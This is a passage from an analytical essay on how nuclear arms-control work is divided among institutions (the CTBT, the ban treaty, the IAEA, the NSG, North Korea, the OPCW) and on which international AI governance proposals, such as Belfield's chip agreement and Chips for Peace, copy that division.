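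But any UN member can submit a draft resolution to the Assembly. Belgium first put the treaty text on the record in Geneva as a national paper. Australia then took an identical text to New York, attached to a resolution that more than 120 countries co-sponsored. On 10 September the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it. The treaty opened for signature two weeks later, and all five nuclear-weapon states signed on the first day.

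Australia's move depended on the two and a half years of work in Geneva. The sponsors presented the text as final, so the Assembly only had to vote on it. Amending it might have undone the compromises on inspections and evidence that had brought in China and the United States.

For the same reason, the sponsors could not remove India's other veto, the 44-state rule. A majority in the Assembly could have deleted it, but Britain, China and Russia might then have refused to sign. India could no longer block the treaty's adoption, but it could still keep the treaty from taking effect, and it tested nuclear weapons less than two years later. The other countries gained a text they could sign and the Preparatory Commission that built the monitoring network.

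States have not repeated this manoeuvre for the proposed ban on producing fissile material for nuclear weapons, although the Conference on Disarmament remains deadlocked. In 2024 Canada, Germany and the Netherlands indicated that countries could negotiate the ban outside the Conference, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The General Assembly could start such talks by majority vote, but it has no finished text to adopt. Pakistan, which has long blocked negotiations in the Conference, could stay away from the new talks.

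### A ban without the nuclear-armed states

The countries behind the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons went further than Australia had. They used the General Assembly to negotiate a treaty from scratch and were willing to finish it without any country that had nuclear weapons.

Many states without nuclear weapons had grown frustrated with the NPT review conferences, where the nuclear-weapon states could weaken or block any text on disarmament. In 2013 and 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people and the environment. These meetings shifted attention from the balance of power between nuclear-armed states to the harm everyone else would suffer, which countries without nuclear weapons could discuss with authority. After the 2015 review conference failed, the UN General Assembly set up a working group on disarmament that was open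 to all states and could make decisions by vote.

In August 2016 the group voted 68 to 22, with 13 abstentions, to recommend negotiations. Australia, which relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence, had hoped for a milder report and called for the vote. It had used the Assembly to bypass India twenty years earlier, but was now in the minority. That December the Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to open negotiations.

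Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica chaired the talks, which took place in New York in two sessions between March and July 2017. A two-thirds majority could settle matters of substance, so no state had a veto. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, as did almost all of the United States' allies. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, cast the only vote against the final text, which passed 122 to 1 with Singapore abstaining.

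The supporters negotiated a binding treaty in a few months, after the Conference on Disarmament had produced none in two decades. The treaty took effect in January 2021, and by March 2026 it had 95 signatories and 74 ratifications. It bans its parties from possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, but it leaves open who would verify a country's disarmament. Its first review conference ended in December 2026 with a joint declaration, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). The parties agreed on help for communities harmed by nuclear testing but postponed a trust fund to pay for it, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports.

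The two review conferences of 2026 ended so differently largely because different states took part. Parties to the ban treaty already agree that nuclear weapons should be illegal, and none of them has any to give up. The treaty's supporters argue that it can still gradually influence states outside it, by making the weapons harder to defend in public and harder for banks and allies to support. The nuclear-armed states say they are not bound by it, and the United States, Britain and France said in July 2017 that they did not intend ever to join. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has reduced its arsenal because of the treaty so far, though a change in attitudes would take longer than nine years to affect warhead numbers.

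Little evidence supports critics' further warning that the new treaty would damage the NPT by giving dissatisfied countries another forum. The ban treaty's members still attend the NPT's conferences and press for disarmament there, and disputes over the ban did not cause the conferences to fail in 2022 or 2026. The last draft in 2026 even kept a reference to the ban treaty. Moving to a new forum ended the deadlock over whether countries could negotiate a prohibition, but not the deadlock over disarmament itself.

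### The Middle East zone

States have taken the proposal for a Middle East without nuclear weapons to several forums. Iran, supported by Egypt, first brought it to the UN General Assembly in 1974, and the Assembly endorses it every year by a large majority. The IAEA's General Conference, where all the agency's members vote, regularly calls on every state in the region to accept full inspections.

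The underlying disagreement is about what should happen first. The Arab states and Iran want Israel to join the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons and open all its facilities to the IAEA, without conditions. Israel wants the countries of the region to first negotiate directly about all their security problems and decide everything by consensus. The Arab states prefer the UN, where they usually have the votes, while Israel prefers a regional meeting run by consensus, where it would have a veto.

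Even a friendly majority shrinks when a resolution names Israel, and at the IAEA it can disappear. A collection by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies includes two Assembly resolutions from 2025. The first supports the zone in general terms and passed by 173 votes to 3, with 3 abstentions. The second calls on Israel to give up its nuclear weapons and join the NPT, and passed by 145 to 6, with 30 abstentions. In the IAEA General Conference, the Arab states won a vote on Israel's nuclear capabilities by 49 to 45 in 2009, but they lost similar votes in 2010 and in each year from 2013 to 2015.

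The 1995 resolution gave the Arab states a stronger claim, because three nuclear-weapon states had sponsored it in exchange for making the treaty permanent. In 2010 the Arab states turned it into a plan for a regional conference in 2012. Finland agreed to host the conference, and the Finnish diplomat Jaakko Laajava consulted the governments involved. Iran announced on 6 November 2012 that it would attend. On 23 November the United States said the conference could not take place because the region's governments had not agreed on the terms. Russia wanted to set a new date no later than April 2013, but this did not happen.

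Israel and several Arab states then met directly five times in Switzerland between October 2013 and June 2014. Israel described the meetings as their first direct contact on the subject in more than twenty years. By Israel's account, the talks stopped when the Arab delegates asked for new instructions. At the 2015 review conference, the Arab states sought a deadline for the regional conference that would apply whether or not Israel agreed to the terms. The United States, Britain and Canada refused, and the review conference did not adopt a final document. The Arab group complained that three NPT parties had blocked the document to protect a country that had never joined the treaty.

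In 2018 the Arab states took the matter back to the General Assembly, which decided that the UN Secretary-General should convene a week-long conference in New York every year until the conference had written a treaty for the zone. Israel and the United States voted against the decision but could not stop it. The decision invited every state in the region and the five nuclear-weapon states, and it required the region's states to decide by consensus. Israel had asked for the consensus rule, but the process started without its agreement, and it has boycotted the sessions.

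Twenty-three regional states attended the first session of the UN conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction in November 2019, with four of the nuclear-weapon states as observers. At the fifth session, in 2024, participants still listed Israel's absence as a key challenge and noted that the United States was the only invited observer that had never attended. Participants broadly agree that a treaty should use the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate instead of duplicating them, but they disagree about whether to require the Additional Protocol. Some want the treaty to take effect only after every state in the region has ratified it, which would let Israel block it just as the 44-state rule let India block the test ban.

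States have mostly repeated their old NPT dispute in the UN process. The process may have made the dispute less disruptive to the NPT, since disagreement over the zone has not caused a review conference to fail since 2015, but the wars in Ukraine and Iran may explain that just as well. The participants have also stated that the UN talks do not replace the 1995 resolution, so they can bring the dispute back to the NPT at any time.

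### Australia's nuclear-powered submarines

In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a partnership under which Australia would acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Their reactors use weapons-grade uranium, and Australia is an NPT party without nuclear weapons.

The NPT bans such a country from making bombs but does not ban military reactors. Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement therefore lets a state withdraw nuclear material from ordinary inspection while using it for a non-explosive military purpose, provided the state first makes an arrangement with the IAEA. No country had used this exception when the partnership was announced.

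China, one of the fiercest critics, argues that paragraph 14 was never meant to cover nuclear-weapon states handing over tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, and that doing so goes against the purpose of the NPT. The three partners reply that the drafters foresaw naval reactors. They add that Australia could not easily turn the fuel into a bomb, because it will receive the fuel in sealed, welded units and will neither enrich uranium nor reprocess used fuel.

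The more serious worry is that a country with worse intentions could claim the same exception to move highly enriched uranium out of inspectors' sight. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it planned to build naval reactors, and Brazil has been developing a nuclear-powered submarine for decades. The agency's arrangement with Australia will probably shape what it can ask of both countries.

The choice of forum affects who sets that precedent. Under the usual procedure, the IAEA's head negotiates with Australia and brings the result to the Board, where China has one vote out of 35 and many members are friendly to the partners. China has instead called for a special process open to all the agency's members. If that process worked by consensus, China would gain a veto.

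China has not managed to bring this about. Since November 2021 it has repeatedly got the subject onto the Board's agenda, which has forced the partners to defend the plan in public. In September 2022 it proposed a critical resolution at the IAEA's General Conference but withdrew it for lack of support. It had also raised the subject at the NPT review conference in August 2022, where Indonesia, a less hostile critic, asked for stricter monitoring of naval fuel. The conference's draft final document only noted the parties' interest in the subject and the importance of open dialogue, and it was not adopted because Russia rejected it over Zaporizhzhia.

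Taking the dispute to New York gave China a larger audience but no new power over the outcome. The review conference could not have forbidden the sale, because the partners would have blocked any such text. It also could not have set the technical terms of an inspection, which remain up to Australia, the agency's staff and the Board.

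## Is the division itself to blame for the regime's weaknesses?

Dividing the work does not seem to have caused most of the nuclear regime's failures, but it has made some of them harder to repair. A 2023 article on nuclear institutions in the *Review of International Political Economy* goes further, arguing that a divided regime tends to keep dividing and copes less well with each new crisis. Other political scientists find that overlapping bodies often settle into complementary tasks. A simpler explanation is that the bodies fail when powerful governments quarrel, however the work is arranged.

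### How fragmentation could feed itself

The article distinguishes two kinds of regime complex. In an integrated one, the bodies have separate tasks and accept that some of them have authority over others. In a fragmented one, they compete for the same tasks and none has final authority. The article describes the nuclear regime of the early 1970s as fairly integrated around the NPT and the IAEA. The regime has since grown from a handful of institutions to more than 50.

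The process begins with a shock, such as India's 1974 test, that makes some governments want new rules. If the central institution cannot agree on them, those governments go to another body or create one. This weakens the central institution's claim to set the rules, so the next dissatisfied government can leave more easily. Governments that can go elsewhere also have less reason to compromise. Package deals become harder too, because different groups of states have to approve the parts that belong to different bodies.

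States that cannot set up their own forum can still block reform in the old one. In the early 1990s, for example, exporters tightened controls on dual-use goods through the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), where most of their customers had no vote. Many NPT parties without nuclear weapons resented this and later resisted new inspection duties. The exporters then went back to the NSG in 2011 and tightened its rules again. Political scientists call such a chain a reactive sequence, because each step responds to the one before.

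The article expects three conditions to make this worse:

- The central institution is weak. The NPT is very hard to amend, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it.
- International officials have little freedom to adapt the rules themselves.
- The main governments want different things.

To test the argument, the article traces decisions in three periods: 1974 to 1990, 1990 to the early 2000s, and 2000 to 2020. The middle period began well because the major powers agreed on much after the Cold War and strengthened the IAEA. After 2000 they relied more on workarounds, including Resolution 1540 and the exemption that let India buy nuclear goods. The article treats the 2017 ban treaty as the starkest example because it arose from old grievances inside the regime, without a new shock.

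### What the three periods cannot show

Tracing decisions in this way can show why governments chose a particular forum, but not how a less divided regime would have handled the same crises, because there is only one nuclear regime to study. The three periods are not independent tests, since each inherited the institutions of the one before. Earlier scholars had also singled out the starting points of these periods as moments of major institutional change, so a study of them is more likely to find shocks leading to new bodies.

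The causes are also hard to separate. Governments disagreed more after 2000, when the number of institutions was also growing, so disagreement could explain both the new bodies and the poor results. The article acknowledges that officials' freedom of action hardly varied throughout the period, so the history cannot test that condition. Its predictions are only probabilistic, and it allows that states may reunite a fragmented regime at any point. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute.

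The NSG's dual-use controls and Resolution 1540, which the article treats as fragmentation that challenged the IAEA's authority, look more like additions to the regime than competition within it. The IAEA did not decide what exporters could sell, and no other body required every government to outlaw private trafficking in weapons materials. The NSG's 1992 rule even made sales depend on IAEA inspections. The exemption for India fits the article's theory better, because it let suppliers give a country outside the NPT benefits that the treaty's parties had meant for states under full inspection.

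### Why overlapping bodies might settle down

Elsig, Kim and colleagues (2024) report that recent studies have found considerable order in many regime complexes, and they cite work by Gehring and Faude on stable divisions of labour. Gehring and Faude note that many governments belong to several overlapping bodies. If such a government gets one body to contradict another, it has to deal with the conflict as a member of both. So even governments that disagree about the rules have a reason to keep the bodies' tasks compatible. Gehring and Faude study two cases, trade in genetically modified crops and patents on medicines.

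Pratt's *Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes* examined more than 2,000 policy documents about counterterrorism, intellectual property and election monitoring. It found that organizations that accepted each other's authority were more likely to concentrate on separate parts of a subject. But organizations with weaker members tended to defer to those with more powerful ones, so a clear division of labour may partly reflect differences in their members' power.

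None of these cases is nuclear, but the conditions behind them help explain the nuclear record. Pratt (2015), in *Regulatory Coordination and Division of Labor in International Regime Complexes*, found that organizations divide their work more readily when they share many members. All the NSG's members belong to the NPT, and the suppliers' rules and the IAEA's inspections support each other. However, most NPT parties are outside the NSG, and the quarrel between suppliers and buyers has never ended. Pakistan belongs to neither the NPT nor the NSG, so it has little stake in keeping them compatible. But it has a veto in the Conference on Disarmament, where states have tried to negotiate a treaty on fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs.

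### North Korea: the inspectors found the problem

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The following month it declared a small amount of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the radioactive waste left over from making it.

The plutonium and waste samples from North Korea should have matched. In a briefing to the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), the agency's head, Hans Blix, compared them to "two gloves which don't match". The waste pointed to plutonium that North Korea had not declared, and the plutonium pointed to waste that inspectors had not seen. The samples also suggested several operations instead of one, but they could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

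The inspectors therefore looked for the waste. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix said that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, so the 5 kilograms needed for a simple bomb would leave about 1,000. In September 1992 North Korea showed two IAEA officials what it called a one-storey building. Satellite pictures from outside the agency, taken during the building's construction, showed a hidden lower floor that looked designed for waste. Other pictures showed workers covering a second site with earth and planting trees on it.

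North Korea refused a special inspection of the two sites, and on 12 March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. This handover took one meeting, compared with almost fifteen months in Iran's recent case. On 11 May the Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to call on North Korea to comply (UN Security Council, 1993), but it imposed no penalty.

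### North Korea: the response moved elsewhere

The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, one day before it was due to take effect. These talks gave North Korea a new argument against the inspectors. In a letter that September, quoted in a report circulated by the United Nations, its atomic energy minister told the IAEA that his country had accepted inspections to carry out a commitment agreed with the United States. He said that letting inspectors maintain and replace their equipment was "more than enough", but the IAEA wanted its full rights under the safeguards agreement.

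In May 1994 North Korea hurriedly unloaded the fuel from its small reactor, in a way that prevented inspectors from working out how much plutonium the reactor had made. The IAEA's Board suspended most technical aid, and North Korea left the agency.

The crisis ended in October with a bilateral deal, the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for two modern power reactors. In March 1995 the United States, Japan and South Korea set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to build them. Until the first reactor was ready, KEDO was also to supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year.

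The *Agreed Framework* divided the response to North Korea's nuclear program among several institutions with different timetables. The IAEA monitored the frozen plants, but the framework did not require North Korea to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until much of the reactor project was complete. South Korea paid a large share of the construction costs. The US Congress, which generally disliked the deal, had to approve about $30 million a year for oil and overheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*.

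Supporters could reply that the delay gave the United States leverage. According to an account published by the Federation of American Scientists (1996), North Korea would receive no key nuclear parts until it had resolved the questions about its past. But the inspection and delivery timetables were on course to conflict. In September 2000 the IAEA estimated that checking North Korea's original declaration would take three to four years (IAEA, *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, 2002). KEDO planned to deliver the first key parts in mid-2005, so inspectors needed to start by mid-2002 at the latest, but North Korea had not agreed even to discuss the work.

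The deal collapsed over a different issue. In October 2002 the United States said that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. KEDO's board stopped the oil shipments, and in December North Korea restarted its plutonium programme and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. Inspectors returned in 2007 under a later deal, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009. The IAEA now relies on satellite images and open sources. By late October 2026 North Korea had finished the exterior of another extension to its Yongbyon enrichment plant, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

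### Would one body have done better?

The division did some harm. Because the United States and the IAEA were both negotiating over inspections, North Korea could treat its legal duty to accept them as a favour to Washington. The American deal with North Korea also postponed the IAEA's questions about the country's past nuclear activities, and the freeze that the IAEA monitored covered only the plutonium plants.

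A single nuclear agency would have faced the same problem. It could have found signs of undeclared plutonium, as the IAEA did, but its members would still have had to decide whether to risk a war to enforce the rules. The bilateral deal offered North Korea something the IAEA could not. It stopped plutonium production at the known plants for eight years and halted work on two much larger reactors. The theory of fragmentation understates the value of governments leaving the usual forum when it has run out of useful options.

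Great-power rivalry does not explain the early failure well either. In 1993 relations among the major powers were unusually good, and Russia voted for the Council's resolution. China resisted pressure on North Korea, but the more important conflict was between North Korea and the United States. Neither trusted the other to keep a bargain that would take a decade to carry out.

### The stalled fissile material treaty

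In March 1995 the Conference on Disarmament agreed to set up a committee to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons. Two months later the NPT parties made the ban one of their goals as part of the deal to extend the treaty. A committee met for a few weeks in 1998, but the Conference never agreed to renew it.

China linked the treaty to negotiations on preventing an arms race in space, which the United States opposed. Pakistan later objected to the way the Nuclear Suppliers Group treated India. The 2023 article uses the deadlock to show how separate institutions hinder package deals.

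That explanation does not fit the dispute between China and the United States well, because both subjects were on the agenda of the same Conference, with the same members and voting rule. In May 2009 the Conference agreed on a package that combined negotiations on fissile material with discussions of space, disarmament and security guarantees for states without nuclear weapons. Pakistan then blocked the arrangements for starting work. The consensus rule let one government stop work on all the issues, even though they had been combined in one forum.

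The explanation fits Pakistan's case better. The NSG had exempted India less than a year earlier, and Pakistan feared that this would help India build more bombs. One possible trade was a similar exemption for Pakistan in return for its consent to the talks. The Conference could not grant an exemption, and the NSG could grant one only if all its members agreed.

Even so, the exemption probably reinforced Pakistan's refusal more than caused it. Pakistan had already argued in the 1990s that a treaty should cover existing stocks as well as future production, because a simple production ban would lock in an Indian advantage. The rivalry with India would remain even if one organization handled both exports and disarmament. Great-power rivalry explains the earlier deadlock over space quite well, but Pakistan's veto has more to do with India.

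### How chemical weapons differ

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, shows that states can combine several functions in one body. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) receives governments' declarations, inspects chemical plants and checks the destruction of weapons. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that a member can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, which the suspected state cannot refuse. No member requested one in the OPCW's first quarter-century, so including a strong power in a treaty does not guarantee that governments will use it.

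| Task | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting civil industry | IAEA | OPCW |
| Checking the destruction of weapons | No standing international body | OPCW |
| Coordinating exporters' controls | NSG and Zangger Committee | Australia Group |
| Deciding whether a state has broken the rules | IAEA Board, for safeguards | OPCW's member states |
| Imposing binding sanctions | Security Council | Security Council |

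One organization, the OPCW, could check both industry and disarmament because the Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for every party. States that had them accepted a duty to destroy them, and by July 2023 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles. The NPT lets five parties keep nuclear weapons for now, so it has no agreed programme of destruction for a similar inspectorate to check. Inspectors checking nuclear disarmament would also have to protect warhead designs.

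Even so, export control stayed separate. The Australia Group, a group of exporting countries, had begun meeting in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. According to an essay published by E-International Relations, states created it to complement the chemical and biological weapons treaties by bringing national experts together. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. The Australia Group also lists equipment, and its members control sales even to countries that have joined the convention.

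Part of the reason may be habit, since the group was older than the OPCW. But its members chose to keep it after the convention took effect, much as the NSG's members kept their group after France joined the NPT. In both cases, exporters wanted to adjust the lists quickly, without giving their customers a vote. This suggests export control would probably have stayed separate even if the rest of the nuclear regime had been a single organization.

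In November 2017 Russia vetoed a Security Council extension for the joint UN–OPCW team that identified who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. The following June the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organization do this work itself, which they could do because it can decide by a two-thirds majority. They had changed forums to get around a veto, as the theory of fragmentation would predict, but the result was a stronger central body. In 2021 the members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organization, though only the Security Council could have imposed binding sanctions.

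### Which functions can share a body?

The chemical case suggests that one organization can handle several tasks when the same states have the same obligations and inspectors can use much of the same evidence. Declarations, inspections and the destruction of weapons met both conditions under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Test-ban monitoring could probably have shared a secretariat with the IAEA, though a merger would not have ended the CTBTO's provisional status.

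Export control and sanctions are harder to include for political reasons. Suppliers want to agree on terms among themselves, and the Security Council's permanent members want to keep their vetoes. Westerwinter and Reinsberg argue in *The consequences of institutional complexity* that states try to avoid creating organizations that perform similar functions for similar members. If so, states have less reason to merge a suppliers' group with a worldwide treaty, because the two have different members.

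This is only one comparison, and chemical weapons were an easier case. By the early 1990s the major powers had much less military use for them than for nuclear weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical stocks. A unified organization may have been possible because governments already agreed on so much, in which case combining the nuclear bodies would not produce the same results.

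## Which AI proposals divide the work as the nuclear regime does?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) copies the nuclear division most closely. It proposes that one international body inspect AI development and a separate agreement control chip exports. Other proposals group the tasks differently or give most of them to one agency. None of the four most detailed proposals has a counterpart to the test-ban monitor or the NPT review conference, and their checks on the countries that lead in AI are weak.

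These plans concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. To train such a model, a developer may run thousands of specialised chips for months to set its weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who obtains the weights can copy them like any other file, so most of the plans concentrate on the training run. They measure its size by compute, the number of computing operations it uses. Chips take the place of uranium in these plans because they are hard to make and developers need them.

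### Belfield's four institutions

| Institution | Task | Likely members | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | License large training runs and the release of models | Each state, for its own companies | Nuclear safety regulators |
| International AI Agency | Set standards, check that states and companies follow them, share benefits | US allies, probably without China | IAEA |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Keep advanced chips from states that do not meet the standards | Chip-producing states and their partners | NPT |
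| Joint project | Train frontier models | The United States, its allies and their companies | The F-35 fighter programme |

Belfield assumes that better models will keep needing more compute. Governments would then have to regulate only five to ten very large companies. He concedes that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if developers learned to train frontier models with far fewer chips.

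Domestic regulation comes first. A company planning a training run of more than about 10<sup>26</sup> operations would notify its government, report how it protects the weights from theft, and share the results of safety tests. Later it might need approval before training the model and again before releasing it.

The International AI Agency would turn these national rules into common standards and monitor compliance. It would also promote access to AI. Belfield takes this double role from the IAEA's Statute. He expects the agency to grow out of the international AI summits and the government institutes that test AI models. At first, its staff would mostly check what companies publish against the rules and independent findings. Inspections of data centres would come last. He points out that the IAEA had existed for thirteen years before states agreed on its model for NPT inspections.

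Members of the Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not meet the agency's standards. Belfield calls the agreement an NPT for AI, but it copies only Article III, the part on safeguards and exports. The condition is stricter than Article III, which requires safeguards on the nuclear material involved in a sale. It is closer to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) rule adopted in 1992, which requires a buyer to accept inspection of all its nuclear activities.

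### A country applies for chips

Belfield mentions Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as large importers that might resent the agreement, because they do not yet regulate frontier AI effectively. Suppose a country in that position wants enough chips to train a frontier model. With all the controls in place, it would go through these steps:

1. It passes a law that makes its AI companies report large training runs, assess the risks, protect the weights and submit to tests.
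2. It joins the agency, whose staff check the law and how companies follow it. They may also monitor data centres remotely by sending puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with a run that nobody reported.
3. Once the country has passed, members of the Secure Chips Agreement may sell it advanced chips in large numbers.
4. Each chip arrives with a unique number in an international registry. Auditors check a random sample, and the last registered holder has to answer for any chip that is missing.

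The chips could also help verify their location. A server sends a chip a coded request and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds would show that the chip was within 300 kilometres of the server.

If the country later broke the rules, exporters would withhold new chips until it complied again. Belfield expects this to hurt the country quickly, because chips become outdated within years or even months, so a stockpile soon loses its value. The country could keep using the chips it already had, unless exporters had built in a feature that slows or stops a chip when it doesn't receive regular approval.

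This penalty would not need a vote in the UN Security Council, so it would avoid the handover at which many nuclear cases have stalled. But Belfield is vague about who decides whether a country has passed. In his summary the agency certifies national regimes, while elsewhere it helps with monitoring and the exporting states reassess a country that has failed. He also gives no voting rule for the agency. If the exporting states make the final decision, they could sell to a friendly country despite a bad report, much as the NSG exempted India from its own rule in 2008.

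The joint project could also reduce the reward that was supposed to make countries join. In its later stages, chipmakers might sell the newest chips first to the project, or for a time only to the project. A country that had met every condition would then get the previous generation of chips, or access to a model the project had trained. That may still be enough for most countries.

### Are chips easier to control than nuclear equipment?

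Belfield argues that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the supply of nuclear dual-use items. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

The number of suppliers matters because a chip has to pass through every step. If a single company makes an essential machine, its government can cut off a buyer on its own. If 59 companies make a suitable machine tool, nearly all the governments concerned have to agree. For example, O'Keefe (2024) notes in *Chips for Peace* that the Dutch company ASML is the only one that can make the lithography machines needed for advanced AI chips, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures 90 per cent of those chips. Belfield concludes that the agreement needs the active participation of only five producers: the United States,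 Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would cover roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so most of the electronics trade would be unaffected.

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of chips, because it sets the chip-making steps with the fewest suppliers beside a list of goods that have many ordinary industrial uses, and it does not count the suppliers of a whole enrichment plant. With so few producers, each also has great power over the rules. France alone kept the main nuclear exporters from requiring full-scope safeguards in the 1970s, and any of the five chip producers could block rules in the same way.

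American policy has not been steady either. The United States drew up a rule that set different limits on chip sales to close allies, arms-embargoed countries and a large middle group. By May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment reported, President Donald Trump's administration was planning to repeal it.

Smuggling seems a smaller problem so far. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American case of one network smuggling at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's advanced chips in about eight months. That is roughly 5,000 chips, if each sells for about $30,000. Belfield estimates that training a model of GPT-5's generation takes a cluster of about 100,000 chips. One such network could not supply a frontier project, though nobody knows how many others there are.

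### A joint project led by Washington

The fourth institution would build frontier models itself. Belfield calculates that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of chips, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. He proposes that the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies share the cost. The data centres would be in the United States, whose government would probably make the final decisions. Allies would be consulted and could withdraw.

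He compares this joint project with one run by private companies and one run by a single government. He ranks the joint project first on five of seven qualities, including safety and legitimacy, second on security, and last on feasibility. The ranking is his own judgement. Its last place on feasibility matters a good deal, because the project would have none of its other advantages if it never started.

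The idea partly resembles the Atomic Development Authority that American officials proposed in 1946, which would also have concentrated the most dangerous work in one organization. But the Authority was meant to serve the whole world, while this project would belong to one alliance. Belfield suggests the International AI Agency could oversee the project. The agency would also track the model weights from the project to licensed companies in member states, much as the IAEA monitors enriched uranium on its way to power stations.

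Belfield's plan divides tasks as the nuclear regime does, but its membership would be that of a Western alliance. China would probably stay outside because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to the existing chip controls and Western fears of espionage. Belfield defends the Secure Chips Agreement as fairer to China than those controls because it at least offers a way to regain access. But China would have to meet the standards of an agency that he expects not to include it. The Soviet Union, by contrast, belonged to the IAEA and was one of the seven governments that started the NSG.

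### Other ways to group the tasks

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" also relies on access to chips to keep members compliant, but it combines more of the functions in one arrangement. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and keeping dangerous models and the means of making them from non-members. A central organization would issue safety standards, and its experts would inspect or evaluate members, who would also assess one another. National governments would do most of the enforcement. Export controls could begin as a new version of COCOM, the committee through which Western countries restricted sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to chips and frontier models.

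Benefit-sharing is more important in O'Keefe's plan than in most of the others. He wants recipient countries to help design the whole package from the start, because many of them feel that the IAEA's programmes fell short of their promises. A country that is given chips or model weights could keep them and leave, so he also looks for forms of help that a defector could not use against the agreement. Paid-for access to a model that runs elsewhere is safer in this respect than a copy of the model.

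Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, begin with eight functions and sort them into four possible institutions:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess risks and opportunities, as the UN's climate panel does for global warming.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and give more countries access to it.
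- An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together and provide them with computing power and models.

Only the second of the four institutions resembles a nuclear watchdog, and even there inspection is optional. Ho and colleagues explain that more intrusive monitoring makes agreement harder to reach, and that states may fear for their secrets. On control of the materials that go into AI, they point to the chip export controls that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands already had. The four institutions need not be linked, but one option is to offer the Collaborative's technology only to states that join the governance regime. Another option borrows from aviation, where states close their airspace to flights from countries without proper certification. Members could likewise refuse to import AI from uncertified countries.

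Klein and Patrick (2024) describe a looser arrangement in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*. They doubt that anyone will design the system as a whole, and expect several bodies to share each of four functions: scientific assessment, standards, access to benefits and collective security. Membership would vary with the task. For example, the UN could agree on broad principles while the G7 set stricter standards and later invited others to adopt them. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering, shows how that can work. It has no treaty, but banks tend to avoid countries on its blacklist.

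Klein and Patrick see two problems with a supplier group modelled on the NSG. The group would have to restrain China while giving it some reason to cooperate, and could control chips far more easily than models and algorithms. They also admit that a regime complex invites gaps, duplicated work and forum shopping, faults that critics find in the nuclear one too. Their main remedy is for governments to agree on shared principles at the start. This looks rather weak given the nuclear record, since the NSG's exemption for India went against a principle that the NPT parties had endorsed.

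The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, a group of 39 experts, also started with functions rather than institutions. Its interim report of December 2023 proposed seven functions, which the UN (2023) described as tasks for "a potential institution". According to a summary of the UN's *Interim Report*, they ranged from regular assessments of AI to emergency response and binding rules on accountability. Klein and Patrick note that the report assumed there would be more than one institution but left open how closely they should be linked. In September 2024, the UN's *Final Report* called for a "distributed architecture".

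One reason the UN body gave was that governance should resemble the technology and be "agile, networked, flexible". Flexibility is useful when the technology changes every few months. But a networked technology does not need a network of regulators. Air travel is also a network, and a single UN agency sets its international safety standards.

### One strong agency instead

In May 2023 three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts". According to Klein and Patrick, the agency would cover every company or government whose AI passed a capability threshold. It would inspect and audit them, enforce safety standards and restrict the use of dangerous systems. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, quickly backed the idea.

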